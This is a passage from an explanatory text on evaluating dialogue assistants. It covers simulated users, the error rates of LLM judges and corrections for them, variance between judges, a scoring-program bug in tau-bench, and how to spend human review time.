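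Training a simulated user on human conversations may also bring the level of the scores closer to that of real people. In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulator without this training rarely made the mistakes that people make and greatly overestimated how well people and a model would answer questions together. After the training, it matched the human results more closely.

### Replacing the simulator

When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the system's success rate across all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *PersonaChatBench*, which gives the same task to simulated users with different needs. In its travel test, a program awards an assistant up to 100 points for recording suitable bookings. One traveller, the "concise planner", privately wants short replies, plain language and a recap before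 committing.

When GPT-6 Luna played this traveller, it expressed only 8.6% of these wishes where they applied, and the 19 assistants scored on average 1.4 points lower than with a neutral traveller. In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol played the traveller and expressed 67.1% of the wishes. The assistant in that run, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 14.8 points lower than with a neutral traveller.

That run had a different assistant as well as a different simulator, so Deng and colleagues cannot say how much of the change each one caused. Still, a test cannot show how an assistant handles wishes that the simulated user never mentions. The usual quality check did not prevent this problem, because a simulated traveller who says little can pass it. The check covers whether the user stayed in role and kept to the facts, and on average 95.7% of the simulated conversations in five subject areas passed.

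Rerunning part of the test with simulators from other developers is a practical safeguard. *HAS-Bench* (2026) did this with four simulators on 60 tasks. Simulated human participation improved the results with all four, but by different amounts. Such agreement makes the direction of a difference more credible, although the simulators can still share a bias, such as being too polite.

### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

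A judge has two error rates. Its *sensitivity* is the share of failed dialogues that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of successful dialogues that it passes. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 dialogues, the expected results are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue failed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
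| Dialogue succeeded | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of the dialogues, eleven times the true failure rate, and only 8% of the flagged dialogues are real failures. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this, because the false flags come from the many successful dialogues. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.91%.

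### Correcting the flagged rate

If testers know both error rates, they can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

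Testers have to estimate the two error rates from a *calibration set* of dialogues that people have labelled. If the set contains 1,000 successful dialogues and the judge's true specificity is 99%, the judge should wrongly flag about ten of them, but it could easily flag eight or twelve by chance.

| False flags in 1,000 successes | Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% | 0.32% |
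| 10 | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 12 | 98.8% | −0.13% |

A difference of two dialogues can triple the estimate or make it negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when checking whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

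*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction unstable even when failures are common. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by ten.

The same paper considers another method, PPI++, which starts from a random sample that people have labelled:

failure rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the whole test − flagged rate in the sample)

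Testers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose human labelers mark 2.0% of 1,000 sampled dialogues as failures, and the judge flags 3.0% of the sample and 3.4% of the whole test. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.0% + (3.4% − 3.0%) = 2.4%. PPI++ needs new human labels for every version of the system, whereas testers can reuse an estimated sensitivity and specificity if the judge's error rates are the same for each version. PPI++ doesn't solve the problem of rare failures, because if the failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 dialogues contains only about one failure.

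### Including the judge's errors in the interval

An interval based only on the number of test dialogues ignores the uncertainty about the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval that includes both, and a way to divide the human labels between failures and successes to make it shorter. For large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

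[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the flagged rate in n test dialogues, θ the corrected failure rate, s the sensitivity estimated from m₁ labelled failures, and c the specificity estimated from m₀ labelled successes. The table uses 100,000 test dialogues, 200 labelled failures and 1,000 labelled successes.

| True failure rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real | Standard error of corrected rate |
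|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | 0.41 points |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% | 0.35 points |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% | 0.36 points |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% | 0.36 points |

The correction works well when the failure rate is 10%. When it is 0.1%, the standard error is more than three times the failure rate, and 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. Running a million dialogues instead of 100,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.355 to 0.353 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.02 points with a million test dialogues, people would have to label about 480,000 successful dialogues. They could get the same precision without a judge by labelling 25,000 randomly chosen dialogues.

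Testers can also calculate the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether points made by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. The researchers resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions and applying the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. In a dialogue test, testers would resample scenarios, which also accounts for clustering.

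If the judge makes no false flags in the calibration set, every simulated specificity is 100%. Drawing specificity from a beta posterior avoids this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used this method to compare two conditions, correcting each separately because a scorer may make different errors on each. With 48 labelled items per condition, the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to show which condition was better.

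### When the judge flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined systems that carry out transactions for real customers over several turns. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one set of dialogues it flagged nothing, and the correction formula cannot recover a failure rate from zero flags. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate.

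That is right if the judge's sensitivity is unknown, but testers who know it can divide the zero-failure bound by it. If no dialogue out of 2,995 is flagged, the bound is 0.10% for a judge that catches every failure, 0.11% for one with a sensitivity of 90%, and 0.5% for one with a sensitivity of 20%. But sensitivity is an average, and a judge can still miss some kinds of failure every time. No number of unflagged dialogues gives a bound on the rate of those failures.

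### Why one judge is not enough to compare systems

Asking the same judge several times removes some of its random error. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to save almost half of the queries by repeating mainly the items whose scores vary most. The method assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero, but a judge that misunderstands a refund policy will keep giving the same wrong verdict.

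A judge may also favour particular systems, for example because it likes long replies and one system writes them. *Judge-by-system variance* is the spread in these preferences. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated it from 350,000 judgments, mostly of 42 systems by nine judge models. The error variance of a system's average score, compared with other systems, is

system × item / n + system × judge / J + (system × item × judge) / (n × J) + run / (n × J × R)

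where each name stands for the variance from that source, n is the number of test items, J the number of judges, and R the number of times each judge scores an item. The second term does not contain n, so more items cannot reduce it, but more judges can.

If this term has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for one judge, a comparison of two systems has a standard error of at least 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, even with unlimited dialogues. Using four judges would halve this minimum to 1.4 points.

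Anand expresses the limit as *reliability*, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. When one of the six current judge models scored replies from 0 to 5, reliability on questions from the benchmark MT-Bench could not exceed 0.798, however many questions the test had. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions required five judges. When the pool included all nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, the limit for a single judge was 0.600, and reaching 0.8 with 30 questions required 25 judges.

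Clearer scoring instructions reduced the number of judges needed. In a matched comparison with eight judges, the number fell from 18 to 3 when they used MT-Bench's own scoring template and reference answers. When judges instead chose the better of two replies, the limit rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so testers need to present each pair in both orders. Testers can use these comparisons to find the better version, but not to measure how often it fails.

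Adding judges removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If all of them overlook the same privacy breach, their average score will be consistent but still wrong. Judges from the same developer are also more alike than judges from different developers. In a separate test with open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times larger between model families than within them.

### When a program is the judge

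Programs that score dialogues avoid the random errors of a language model, but a fault in one can affect every result. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault after running 4,320 dialogues with *τ-bench*. To check a result, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database, carries out the correct actions and leaves the database in that state. Chen's own software then scored each dialogue again, so it often compared the correct solution with itself. Repairing the fault lowered the measured success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The fault had added 24 to 34 percentage points depending on the system, so it also changed which system ranked first.

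A simple precaution is to test the judging program on dialogues with known outcomes, including some in which the system did nothing, before relying on its verdicts.

A program can also apply its rule perfectly and still disagree with customers. Zhou and colleagues found that participants saw success in 70.6% of the dialogues that *τ-bench*'s program failed, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it passed. Customers may not know the shop's policy, so they are not always right. The written criterion has to state whether success depends on the database or on the customer's view.

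### Where to spend human time

People can read only a small part of a large test, so it matters which dialogues they read. Suppose a shop runs 20,000 simulated dialogues with a true failure rate of 0.1% and checks them with the judge from the earlier example. The judge should flag about 218 dialogues, of which about 18 are real failures.

| Human work | Dialogues | Hours at 15 minutes each | Purpose |
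|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 218 | 55 | Remove false flags and find failures to repair |
| Review a random sample of unflagged dialogues | 600 | 150 | Check whether the judge misses many failures |
| Run and review dialogues with real users | 90 | 23 | Check whether simulated users are realistic |

Reviewing every flag makes the uncertain specificity irrelevant, because people have removed the false flags. The estimate becomes

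failure rate = confirmed failures / (number of dialogues × sensitivity)

which is 18 / (20,000 × 0.9) = 0.1%. If the testers estimated the sensitivity from 200 known failures, the standard error is about 0.024 points, compared with 0.36 points for the correction based on unreviewed flags.

This estimate depends on the sensitivity being right. Known failures usually come from complaints, guided tests or transcripts that testers altered on purpose, and they may be easier to spot than failures nobody has found yet. The sample of 600 unflagged dialogues helps check the sensitivity. If it is 90%, only about two failures remain among the 19,782 unflagged dialogues, and the sample has a 6% chance of including at least one. If it is only 20%, about 72 remain, and the chance is 89%. Even one failure in the sample is therefore a strong sign that the sensitivity is lower than assumed. Finding none is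 weaker evidence that the sensitivity is right, because this would still happen 58% of the time with a judge that misses half of all failures.

The reviewers should see flagged and unflagged dialogues in random order, without the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the verdict, which can bias people towards agreeing with it. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second person should read some of the same dialogues.

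About 90 dialogues with real users give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 22.2% and 36.4%. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, they would cost roughly $500 to $600. Ninety dialogues are too few to check the failure rate of a system that fails once in 1,000 dialogues, but they can show whether real users write shorter messages, leave out order numbers or give up earlier than the simulated users do. The testers can then change the simulator and rerun the test.

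Zhou and colleagues recommend that the human set cover each subject area and include both easy and hard tasks. When testers compare two versions, they should run both with people and report whether the version that did better with simulated users also does better with real ones.
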